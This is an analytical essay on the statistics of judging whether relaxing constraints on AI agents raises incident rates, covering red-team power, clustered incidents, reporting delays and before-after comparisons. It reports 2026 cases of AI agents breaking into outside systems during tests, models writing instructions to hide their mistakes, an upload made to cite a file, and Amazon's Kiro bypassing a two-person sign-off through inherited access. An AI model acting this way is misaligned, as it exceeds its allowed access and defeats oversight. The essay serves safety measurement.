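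When Kalra and Paddock compared driverless cars with people, they treated the human rate as known. They acknowledged that this made their figures a best case, because people's driving changes over time and many crashes go unreported. Human mileage is plentiful, since Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, found in its own airbag data that extending the human comparison beyond about 100 million miles barely narrows the confidence interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller count. A company that loosens a constraint on its AI system rarely has such a large baseline. Its record under the tighter setting may be no longer than its record under the looser one, in which case it needs the full two-sample figure.

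The times in the RAND table are out of date, although the mileages still hold. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million through March, so the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter. That is a rate of about 200 million a year, compared with about 22 million for RAND's hypothetical 100 cars. At its current rate, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles.

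This mileage is ample for measuring injuries. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 183 such crashes, compared with 1,024 predicted by the human benchmark, and about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with 58. Even a count as low as 3 is strong evidence when 58 were expected. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction in these serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. Detecting a large improvement in a more common outcome takes far less driving than the billions of miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for a modest improvement in a very rare one.

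At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. The table gives the 95% upper limit on a fleet's death rate after that distance, for several possible death counts.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

None of these limits is below 1.09, so even zero deaths could not show at the 95% level that the fleet has a lower death rate than the national average. With zero deaths, the fleet would need less than 4 million more miles to show this, about a week of driving at the recent pace, so it makes little sense to treat the threshold as a sharp one. But with a single death, it would need 435 million miles in total. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo advises against using a national average, and its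 own benchmarks cover the surface streets of the cities where it operates.

Waymo's published category combines serious injuries with deaths. The large reduction in this combined category is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because fatal crashes and serious-injury crashes have much in common. This is an inference from a more common harm to a rarer one, and the death count is too small to confirm it. A company that cited a fall in minor coding-agent incidents as evidence about extreme ones would be making the same inference over a much wider gap.

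### Clean red-team tests

Developers can collect data without waiting for real users by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. A developer can run thousands of such prompts in a day. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much these tests can show. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher at a security company's laboratory, and its harm rates are assumptions, but the mathematics is standard and easy to check.

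Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a model gives harmful answers half as often as the old one, at 0.5% of prompts instead of 1%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With these rates, the squared term is 6.183, the bracket is 0.014875 and the denominator is 0.000025. This gives 3,679 prompts for each version, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, needs 4,670. At 3,679 prompts, the developer would expect about 18 harmful answers from the better version and 37 from the worse one, nearly the same counts as in the comparison of incident periods. Detecting a doubling from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number of prompts.

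Public test sets are much smaller. Kaur examined eight, and none reached 80% power for this comparison. The largest had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, had 23% power.

A clean result can be informative even without a comparison between two versions. Kaur measures its value with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the model is in the riskier of two states divided by its probability if the model is in the safer one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio well below 1 favours the safer state. For example, if a model's true rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the probability of 520 clean answers is 0.999^520, or 59%, in the riskier state and 0.9995^520, or 77%, in the safer one. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.77, which is also about 0.77. Someone who initially gave the riskier state a 50% probability should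 lower it only to about 44%.

When harm is more common, the same 520 prompts provide much stronger evidence. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a clean run is about 0.07, and a 50% belief falls to 7%. Even one harmful answer out of 520 would count in the model's favour, because the riskier state would normally produce about five. If the safer rate is always half the riskier one, the number of clean prompts needed for a given amount of evidence is inversely proportional to the harm rate. Kaur calculates that reaching a likelihood ratio of 0.1 takes 458 clean prompts if the riskier rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

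Likelihood ratios can also help interpret an incident record. For extreme incidents at the invented service, the probability of a clean year is 79% if the relaxation doubled the risk and 89% if it changed nothing, a ratio of 0.89. A manager who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely would lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to 47% after a clean year. For a tenfold increase compared with no change, the ratio is 0.34, and the probability of the increase would fall from 50% to 25%. A clean year is therefore some evidence against a drastic increase in risk, but almost none against a moderate one.

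A single extreme incident in the first year would raise the estimated probability that the incident rate had doubled from 50% to about 64%. This is a larger change than a clean year would have produced, but it is still far from proof, because the old setting would also have produced such an incident about once in eight years. The company would probably reverse the relaxation, and might well be right to do so given how harmful another incident could be, even though it would not have shown that the relaxation caused the first one.

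### Why small samples exaggerate increases

A small sample can only give a statistically significant result when the count is extreme, so significant results from small samples overstate the effect on average. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a type M error, with M for magnitude. A company that finds a significant increase in a small sample therefore can't conclude that the increase is big, even if it is real.

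The table shows how large the exaggeration can be. It assumes the invented service's old rate is known to be one serious incident a month, and that the relaxation has doubled the true rate. The alarm is set at the lowest count that keeps false alarms to 5% or less.

| Months of data | Incidents needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm | Average apparent rate ratio when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
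| 1 | 4 | 14% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 39% | 2.8 |
| 9 | 15 | 79% | 2.2 |

With one month of data, a result can be significant only if there are at least four incidents, so any significant result will look like at least a fourfold increase, even though the true ratio is 2 in every row.

If the company put the apparent ratio of 4.5 into the expected-harm formula, it would calculate that the relaxation adds $21 million a year in serious losses, when the true figure is $6 million. If it responded by adding a filter, the next month's count would probably be lower even if the filter were useless, because the month that set off the alarm was unusually bad. The company might then credit the filter with the fall. Statistically significant improvements from small samples are exaggerated for the same reason, so a company that announces a dramatic drop in harm after a short trial should expect a smaller drop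 later.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) came across a false safety finding of this sort while studying models that train on their own output. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on its own correct solutions to maths problems and checked whether it then refused harmful requests less often. On a set of 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, the equivalent of one prompt switching from refusal to compliance. The result would still have been easy to publish, because it fitted earlier reports that such training weakens safety.

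The effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three runs of this larger test used the same stored models, so any difference between runs had to come from the measurement. The refusal rate changed by −5, −1 and −0.5 points for the model in the 10-prompt test, and by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for another version, trained on whichever answer the model gave most often.

The reading of −11.5 was statistically significant, so a team that had run only that test could have reported a serious loss of safety, with a confidence interval to support it. In that run, a fall had to be larger than about 8 points to be significant, so a true fall of one or two points could have reached significance only if the test greatly exaggerated it. Xu and colleagues concluded that any real change was smaller than about 11 points, roughly the smallest change that 50 prompts could reliably detect. They declined to call the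 training harmless, because a fall of several points would matter and their test could easily have missed it.

### Incidents that share a cause

All the sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that incidents are independent. If one faulty update can destroy many databases at once, the company needs larger samples than these.

Survey statisticians handle a similar problem with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. If the observations come in groups of m, and the correlation between members of a group is ρ, then

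design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Red-team prompts come in groups because testers often write many variations of the same template. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. A test of 1,000 such prompts has an effective sample size of about 290. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of their 50 refusal prompts and measured a design effect between 1.8 and 2.8, so their 200 responses had an effective sample size of about 70 to 110.

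The same problem makes some published results hard to interpret. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so a reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to harm (the 95% interval is 0.3% to 3.1%), but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

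For incident counts, the inflation depends on how many incidents each cause produces. If causes arise independently and S is the number of incidents from one cause, the variance of the total count is larger than the Poisson formula predicts by a factor of

average of S² ÷ average of S

Suppose that at the invented service nine causes in ten destroy one database each and the tenth destroys eleven. The average number per cause is 2 and the average square is 13, so the variance is 6.5 times what it would be if every database loss had a separate cause. Detecting a doubling would then take about 117 expected incidents instead of 18. At one serious incident a month, the wait on each side of the comparison rises from 18 months to nearly ten years.

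If the company ignored the clusters, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time would raise them about 26% of the time, because several incidents from one bad update could look like a change in the underlying rate. The company could also read too much into clean periods. With an average of two incidents per cause, a new cause arises only every two months. The chance of three clean months at the old rate is then 22% instead of 5%, so the rule of three requires six clean months rather than three.

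Counting each shared cause once, as the previous section recommended, recovers much of the lost statistical power. The company would need 18 expected causes in the tighter period, which would take three years at one every two months. That is twice the 18 months needed if all the incidents were independent, but less than a third of the time needed if the company counted clustered incidents one by one. The company also has to investigate each incident well enough to tell which ones share a cause. The investigators should not know which setting each incident came from, because merging several incidents into one under the looser setting would make that setting look safer.

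Counting causes can miss one kind of harm. A relaxation might leave the number of faults unchanged but let each one spread further before anyone stops it, for example because the agent no longer waits for approval between steps. The number of destroyed databases would then rise while the rate of causes stayed the same. The company should therefore also track the number of incidents per cause. That number is hard to estimate reliably, because the largest clusters of incidents are rarer than the causes themselves and an average over a few dozen causes can depend almost entirely on one of them.

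## Allowing for the delay before incidents come to light

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the company knows about every incident by the time it counts them. In practice, an incident is recorded only after the harm has developed and people have noticed it, traced it to the AI system, judged its severity and reported it. The time this takes, called the reporting delay, makes the most recent weeks look safer than they were. Just after the company relaxes a constraint, those weeks are its only evidence about the looser setting.

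### Delays in three cases from 2026

Some of the best-documented delays involve incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during their developers' training runs and tests. These incidents show how long it can take for one to come to light, even when the developer holds the logs. They are not evidence about whether relaxing constraints is safe, because none of them happened after a constraint on a public product was relaxed.

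On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after finding it in a review of past agent activity. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company began this review only after the Hugging Face attack in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the incident "low" in impact. The public learned of it on 24 September.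 The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would ask why.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, came to light much faster because the victim noticed it. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and the company cut off their access on 13 July. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Simon Willison, reports that on 20 July OpenAI was investigating a breach of its own systems and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that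 both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement the next day (Fortune, 2026).

Fewer dates are available for Anthropic's case. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The earliest of these tests took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026) in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) report in *Deviant Machines* that a later review found a fourth incident that Anthropic's first scan of its transcripts had missed.

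| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 11 to 13 July | From April |
| Detection | By 12 August | About 11 July | By 30 July |
| Link to the AI system | By 12 August | 20 July | By 30 July |
| Classification | 15 September | By 16 July | 30 July, revised in September |
| Public report | 24 September | 16 July, with OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July, with the fourth case in September |

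The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. Detection took up to 54 days, emailing the agency about it took another 29, and the public announcement came 14 days after that. At Hugging Face, detection was quick, but finding out whose agents were responsible took nine days. The measured delay also depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion, but an OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble as early as late May, more than seven weeks before anyone made the link.

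An incident's classification can change after the first report, so a company that grades each incident only once, when the report arrives, will leave some in the wrong tier. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologised for the breach, and IT-Online's account of it lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents. In July, it described them as mainly operational failures, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing this.

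Less serious cases also show delays. On 16 September, OpenAI announced a reporting scheme in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected model behaviour. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates of 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so publication came 114, 69 and 38 days after discovery. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, one of the incidents, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it, happened in October 2025. This is probably the upload that OpenAI discovered on 25 May, in which case discovery took about seven months. In another case, models in training wrote themselves instructions to hide mistakes. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that the monitor that caught this covered only 20% of samples and took six weeks to catch it.

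In all these cases the agent's action and the breach happened together. Other harm takes time to develop. Someone may become dependent on a chatbot over several months, and a bug in an agent's code may destroy data long after the coding session ends. The company should therefore assign each incident to the constraint in force when the system acted. If it used the date of discovery, harm caused under the tighter constraint but discovered after the relaxation would count against the looser one. For example, OpenAI's review found in mid-August breaches that had happened in June. Counting them by discovery date would make August look more dangerous than June.

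### How much a short window misses

In a simple model of delay, each unreported incident has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, however old it is. Delays then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean delay is d days, the probability that an incident comes to light within x days is 1 − e^(−x/d).

Now suppose the company watches for T days after a relaxation and counts on the last day. An incident from the first day has had T days to surface, while one from the last day has had almost none. If incidents happen evenly through the window, averaging over it gives

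visible share = 1 − (d/T) × (1 − e^(−T/d))

This example assumes that the invented coding-agent service has a median delay of 60 days, close to the time OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. For exponential delays, the mean is the median divided by ln 2, so d is about 87 days. After 90 days, d/T is 0.96 and e^(−T/d) is 0.35, which gives a visible share of about 38%. The table compares windows of different lengths with earlier periods of the same length and exposure, whose reports have all come in.

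| Time since the relaxation | Share of incidents visible | Apparent rate ratio if the risk is unchanged | Apparent rate ratio if the risk doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 90 days | 38% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 180 days | 58% | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 1 year | 77% | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| 18 months | 84% | 0.84 | 1.68 |

After 90 days, a relaxation that doubled the risk would appear to have cut it by about a quarter. At the invented service, customers would have suffered six serious incidents on average, but the company would know of only about two, compared with three in an ordinary 90-day period before the change. A harmless relaxation would appear to have cut the risk even more.

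A clean record is also weaker evidence when reports are delayed. With prompt reporting, three months without a serious incident would put the 95% upper limit at one a month. With this delay, those three months are only as informative as about five weeks of fully reported data, so the limit rises to 2.6 a month. The service would need a clean record of nearly five and a half months to bring the limit back down to one a month.

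Reporting delay removes a smaller share of the data in a long comparison. Multiplying the visible share by T gives the equivalent length of fully reported time, which is close to T − d for long windows. The company loses about one mean delay, or three months, so it needs about 21 months instead of 18 to detect a doubling of serious incidents. Reporting delay is therefore most dangerous when a company checks early and the results look reassuring.

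Real delays are less regular than this. An unrelated attack prompted the search that uncovered the Medicare breach, and such a search can reveal many old incidents at once after months without reports. Some delays will also be far longer than an exponential distribution would predict, so even after a year, a count can be well below its final value.

### Correcting recent counts

The company can wait for late reports before counting incidents. If it closes the window after 90 days but keeps collecting reports about that window for another 90, the share of the window's incidents that have come to light rises from 38% to 78%. Waiting 180 days instead raises it to 92%. This method needs no statistical model, but users remain exposed to the looser setting during the wait unless the company restores the constraint.

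If the company can't wait, it can compare the two periods at the same age. For the tighter period, it counts only the incidents it knew about by day 90 of that period, rather than the final total. As long as delays have not changed, both counts fall short by the same proportion and the ratio is right on average. This method requires a record of when each incident happened and when its report arrived. It also discards most of the data on the tighter period, which leaves very small numbers to compare.

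Insurers and epidemiologists often keep the full past record and scale up the recent counts instead. They use older cases to estimate what share normally surfaces within one month, two months and so on, then use those shares to estimate how many recent cases have not yet surfaced. The next table shows this calculation for the invented service 90 days after its constraints were relaxed. The shares come from the exponential model, and the reports are invented.

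| Month after the relaxation | Share normally known by day 90 | Serious incidents known so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 1 |
| Second | 40% | 1 |
| Third | 15% | 0 |

If we assume a constant rate across the three months, dividing the total count by the total of the shares gives 2 ÷ 1.13, or about 1.8 serious incidents a month, compared with the old rate of 1. This is better than dividing each month's count by its own share, which would give zero for the third month even though hardly any incidents from that month could have surfaced yet.

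The correction removes the false impression that incidents fell, but it cannot supply the missing reports. With only two known incidents, the 95% interval for the monthly rate runs from about 0.2 to 6.4, so the company still can't estimate the rate with any precision.

A company that estimates delays from recent incidents will underestimate them, because incidents with long delays have not yet surfaced. Suppose the true median delay is 60 days, but the company looks only at incidents that both happened and surfaced in the last 90 days. It would find a median of about 21 days and conclude that 68% of recent incidents were visible, when the true share is 38%. Even after it corrected for delay, a doubling of the risk would appear as a rise of about 11%. The company can avoid this by using only incidents old enough for nearly all reports to have arrived, or a method that allows for the longest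 delay each incident could have shown by now. The same bias affects the public cases from 2026, which do not include any incident from the same summer with a two-year delay.

### When the relaxation changes the delay

All these corrections assume that incidents take as long to surface after the relaxation as before it, which is often untrue. When a coding agent asks for approval before each command, the user is watching and may see the damage at once. If the agent works alone for hours, the user may not discover a missing table until someone needs it. The delay can also get shorter if the company adds monitoring when it relaxes the constraint, as a careful company would.

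| What changed | True rate ratio | Rate ratio after 90 days, corrected for the old 60-day median |
|---|---|---|
| Risk doubled, delay unchanged | 2 | 2.0 |
| Risk doubled, median delay rose to 120 days | 2 | 1.2 |
| Risk unchanged, median delay fell to 30 days | 1 | 1.5 |

In the second row, most of the increase disappears because incidents surface more slowly. In the third, the company sees a 50% rise that never happened and may punish itself for monitoring better. (A change in monitoring can also alter how many incidents the company ever finds, which makes it a confounder as well.)

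More sophisticated statistics can't make the early counts reliable. In the first weeks, the number of reports depends mainly on the incident rate divided by the mean delay. If the rate and the delay both double, reports arrive at almost the same pace as before. By day 30, the company would expect to know of about 0.16 serious incidents, compared with 0.15 if nothing had changed. The difference becomes visible only later, when reports keep coming in after they would normally have stopped.

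The company can reduce the problem by finding some incidents without relying on users to notice them. It could inspect a random sample of sessions a fixed number of days after they end, using the same procedure before and after the relaxation. This works for minor incidents, but a sample would have to be enormous to contain many serious ones. To find those, the company could check every customer database the agent had touched, if customers allowed it. Faster alerts also help. After the July attack, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes at any time of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It is best to make such a change well before a relaxation, so that it covers the periods before and after.

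### Incidents that never come to light

Early counts leave out both delayed and unreported incidents, and the two cannot be told apart at that stage. Waiting brings only the delayed incidents into the record.

If the company always learns of the same share of incidents, under-reporting leaves the rate ratio correct but still hides harm. Suppose the company running the invented service learns of only one serious incident in four. One recorded incident a month would then mean four actual incidents, and a doubling would add 48 destroyed databases a year instead of 12. At the invented average of $500,000 each, the added loss would be $24 million a year, so a margin of 2 based on the recorded count would allow four times as much added harm as the company intended.

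If relaxing the constraints changes the share of incidents that get reported, the ratio is wrong as well. For example, if the risk doubles while reporting falls from 50% to 25%, the number of reported incidents stays the same, no matter how much time passes.

A company can detect an incident and still not report it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* describes a Reuters investigation into agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. The wiki case was detected and attributed but not classified as an incident, so anyone relying on the public record would have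 missed it without the journalists' work.

Estimating how many incidents went unreported requires a second, independent source of reports. Suppose that over three years the invented service's support desk recorded 24 serious incidents and an insurer recorded 15, with 10 on both lists. The support desk recorded 10 of the insurer's 15, or two thirds. If it recorded two thirds of all incidents, the true total is about 24 ÷ (2/3) = 36. The two lists together contain 29, so about seven are missing. This method usually underestimates the number missing, because spectacular incidents tend to reach both lists and obscure ones neither. It is useless when each list has only one or two serious incidents, as would be the case soon after a relaxation.

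Other industries have achieved high reporting rates by collecting reports from many sources. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Staff of the air traffic organisation supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that others also filed. AI has no comparable reporting system. Its public incident databases depend on volunteers, and Wei and Heim find that they lack support from industry and often the information needed to learn from an incident. A bird strike is also much easier to recognise than a chatbot's part in a suicide, so 91% is an optimistic target for many AI harms.

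### What reporting rules would add

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes a government reporting system for AI modelled on those for medicines and transport. Its designers would have to specify which events count, what a report contains, who must file it and by when, who receives it, and what penalties or protections apply. Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keeping the rest voluntary, because broad or vague duties discourage participation or flood the system with poor data. This seems right for serious incidents, where each missing report matters, but it would make comparisons between severity tiers unreliable because the record of severe harm would be much more complete than the record of minor harm.

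Wei and Heim add that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment well. Engineers who expect their reports to lead to fines will submit fewer. If the threat of fines grew during the period used to check a relaxation, the number of reported incidents could fall without any change in safety.

As of July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China required companies to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content, which is not the same as harm. The EU's AI Act would require serious incidents to be reported to national regulators, but the EU has since moved the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian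 government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that, after the Medicare breach, a rapid Australian government review was examining whether AI companies should have notification and reporting duties.

A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident shortens only the delay after that point. If OpenAI had told Australia about the Medicare breach on the day the company recorded it, the agency would have heard 29 days sooner, but still nearly eight weeks after the event. To shorten that remaining delay, the law would also have to require companies to look for incidents. A reporting law limited to severe harm might not have covered this breach, because the affected agency rated its impact as low.

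OpenAI's voluntary reporting scheme aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but it sets no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have been treated as a complex case. The gravest incidents may therefore appear last, and a reader who checked the published cases soon after constraints were loosened would then see mostly mild ones. OpenAI also warned that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. They don't include exposure figures, and OpenAI's staff decide which cases to publish.

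Regular reports could be more useful for measuring rates. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The six-month cycle adds an average delay of three months between an incident and the end of the reporting period, plus the time OpenAI takes to prepare the report. With a median reporting delay of 60 days, OpenAI would know of only 58% of the latest period's incidents when it ended. For outsiders to correct for this, each report would have to give incident counts and exposure by the date the system acted, and revise the figures for earlier periods as late cases arrived. Readers could then see how much the counts for earlier periods had grown between reports and apply that growth to the newest counts.

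## Comparing looser and tighter settings

To tell whether loosening a constraint raised the incident rate, the company needs to estimate what the rate would have been under the tighter setting. It can base that estimate on an earlier period, on other users, or on a randomly chosen group of users. Each option depends on a different assumption, and all of them require the company to know how permissive each session actually was.

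### Measuring permissiveness

The simplest measure of looseness has two values, such as approval prompts on or off. An ordered scale has several levels. In Claude Code, for example, the user approves actions in manual mode, a classifier checks them in auto mode, and bypass mode skips permission checks. The company could also calculate the share of actions that run without human approval, which can vary widely between sessions in the same mode.

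A mode's name can be a poor guide to how tight its constraints are in practice. Claude Code users can write allow-rules, which let chosen commands run without a permission prompt. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. Many "manual" sessions were therefore quite loose. Auto mode sets these broad rules aside, so for these users it checks commands that previously ran unchecked.

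This makes it hard to place auto mode on a single scale. The table uses invented figures for a session with 100 actions that could do damage.

| Configuration | Approved by a person | Checked by the classifier | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode, no allow-rules | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Manual mode, broad allow-rules | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Auto mode | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Bypass mode | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the company measures the share of actions taken without human approval, auto mode scores 100%, the same as bypass mode. If it measures the share taken with no check at all, auto mode scores 0%, the same as the strictest manual mode. Both scores are misleading because a classifier and a person miss different things. The company would do better to treat the four configurations as separate categories and compare them in pairs.

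Researchers also define levels of autonomy differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* has four levels and puts an agent that needs confirmation for consequential actions on the second lowest. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has two levels and classes an agent as high autonomy if it takes the lead while the user only approves its proposals. A coding session with approval prompts could therefore count as fairly tight under the first scheme and loose under the second.

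A constraint can also exist in a company's rules without restricting the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon normally required two people to sign off on changes to live systems, but the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the requirement. An analyst who relied on the written policy would count this incident under a tight setting.

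The company also needs a rule for sessions that change mode partway through. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so in some sessions that end in manual mode, the agent had kept trying dangerous actions. If the company assigned each incident to the mode in force when it happened, it would blame manual approval for some trouble that began in auto mode. It can avoid this by assigning the whole session to the mode in which it started.

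### A regression for incident rates

Analysts usually compare incident rates with a Poisson regression. In its simplest form, the model is

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + β₀ + β₁ × L

where L is 1 for the looser setting and 0 for the tighter one. The log(exposure) term is called an offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the exposure always doubles the expected number of incidents. The model then gives e^β₀ as the incident rate under the tighter setting and e^β₁ as the rate ratio.

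With only these terms, the regression gives the same ratio as dividing one rate by the other, but the analyst can also add terms for anything else that might affect the rate, such as the month or the type of work. If the scale has several levels, each level above the tightest should have its own coefficient. Entering the levels as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 would force the estimated risk to change by the same factor at each step. There is no reason to expect that pattern when one step removes a person and adds a filter.

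Rare incidents limit how many coefficients the model can include. A common rule of thumb is about ten incidents per coefficient, and in a year the hypothetical coding-agent service would record only enough serious incidents for one coefficient. Clustered incidents also make the standard confidence intervals too narrow, so the analyst should use a version of the model that accounts for clustering.

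### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of loosening a constraint only if nothing else that affects the incident rate changed at about the same time. It is the natural choice when everyone switched at once or when the company has no record of who used which setting.

Blood services have used this design to check the effect of relaxing a rule meant to prevent a rare and severe harm. To keep HIV out of the blood supply, many countries barred men who had had sex with men from giving blood, either permanently or for a set period after the last such contact (a deferral). Between 1996 and 2000, Australia's states and territories replaced permanent bans and five-year deferrals with a 12-month deferral. Seed, Kiely and colleagues compared the five years before each state's change with the five years after in *No evidence of a significantly increased risk of transfusion-transmitted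 human immunodeficiency virus*.

| | Five years before | Five years after |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 4,025,571 | 4,964,628 |
| HIV-positive donations | 24 | 24 |
| HIV-positive donations per million | 5.96 | 4.83 |

The rate ratio is 4.83 ÷ 5.96, or 0.81. In the regression, β₁ is the natural logarithm of 0.81, about −0.21, and its standard error is √(1/24 + 1/24), about 0.29. The 95% interval for the ratio is therefore 0.46 to 1.43, which matches the one Seed and colleagues report.

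This relaxation would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1.5 or 2, but not with a margin of 1.25. Seed and colleagues do not report the study's power. The square-root method, adapted to their two-sided test, gives a study of this size 80% power only if the rate rises by about 90%. Now that the data are in, the interval is more useful than this power calculation, because it shows that the data are hard to reconcile with a rise above 43%. *Is Having Sex with Other Men a Risk Factor for Transfusion-Transmissible Infections*, a systematic review, describes results of this kind as imprecise because so few donors were infected.

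Seed and colleagues achieved even this precision only by counting infected donations that testing had caught, which are near misses. The harm itself is an infected patient, and Australia had recorded only one case of HIV transmission by transfusion since it began testing all donations in 1985. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a review of modelling studies, found predicted increases of 0.001 to 0.12 infected units per million donations under relaxed rules. Even the largest of these increases would have added less than one infected unit over Australia's five years of looser rules, so counting infected patients could not have confirmed or refuted the prediction.

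The same difficulty appears in Canadian Blood Services' *Risk of HIV did not change with expanding eligibility criteria*, which covers 10.2 million donations and three successively shorter deferrals. The researchers found four new infections among donors in the period they studied after the last relaxation, and estimated the remaining risk at 0.05 per million donations, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.371. The upper limit is more than seven times the estimate, and the interval is wider than the largest increase in the modelling studies.

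Information about causes can help when incident counts are small. Among infected Australian donors who disclosed a risk factor, the number reporting sex between men rose from 2 of 15 before the change to 5 of 16 after it. The increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). All five had had sex with a man within the previous 12 months, so even the new rule would have excluded them if they had answered truthfully. Seed and colleagues conclude that the risk depends more on whether donors comply than on the length of the deferral. But a shorter deferral could also have attracted more donors, including some who broke the new rule, and they acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

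The United States later made a similar change, replacing a permanent ban with a 12-month deferral. *HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors and transfusion risk* (2020) reports that new HIV infections among first-time donors then went from 2.62 to 2.85 per 100,000 person-years. The ratio is 1.09, with a rough interval of 0.6 to 2 if the two estimates are treated as independent. The study covered 4.8 million first-time donations, according to ContagionLive, but its data cannot rule out an increase of more than half.

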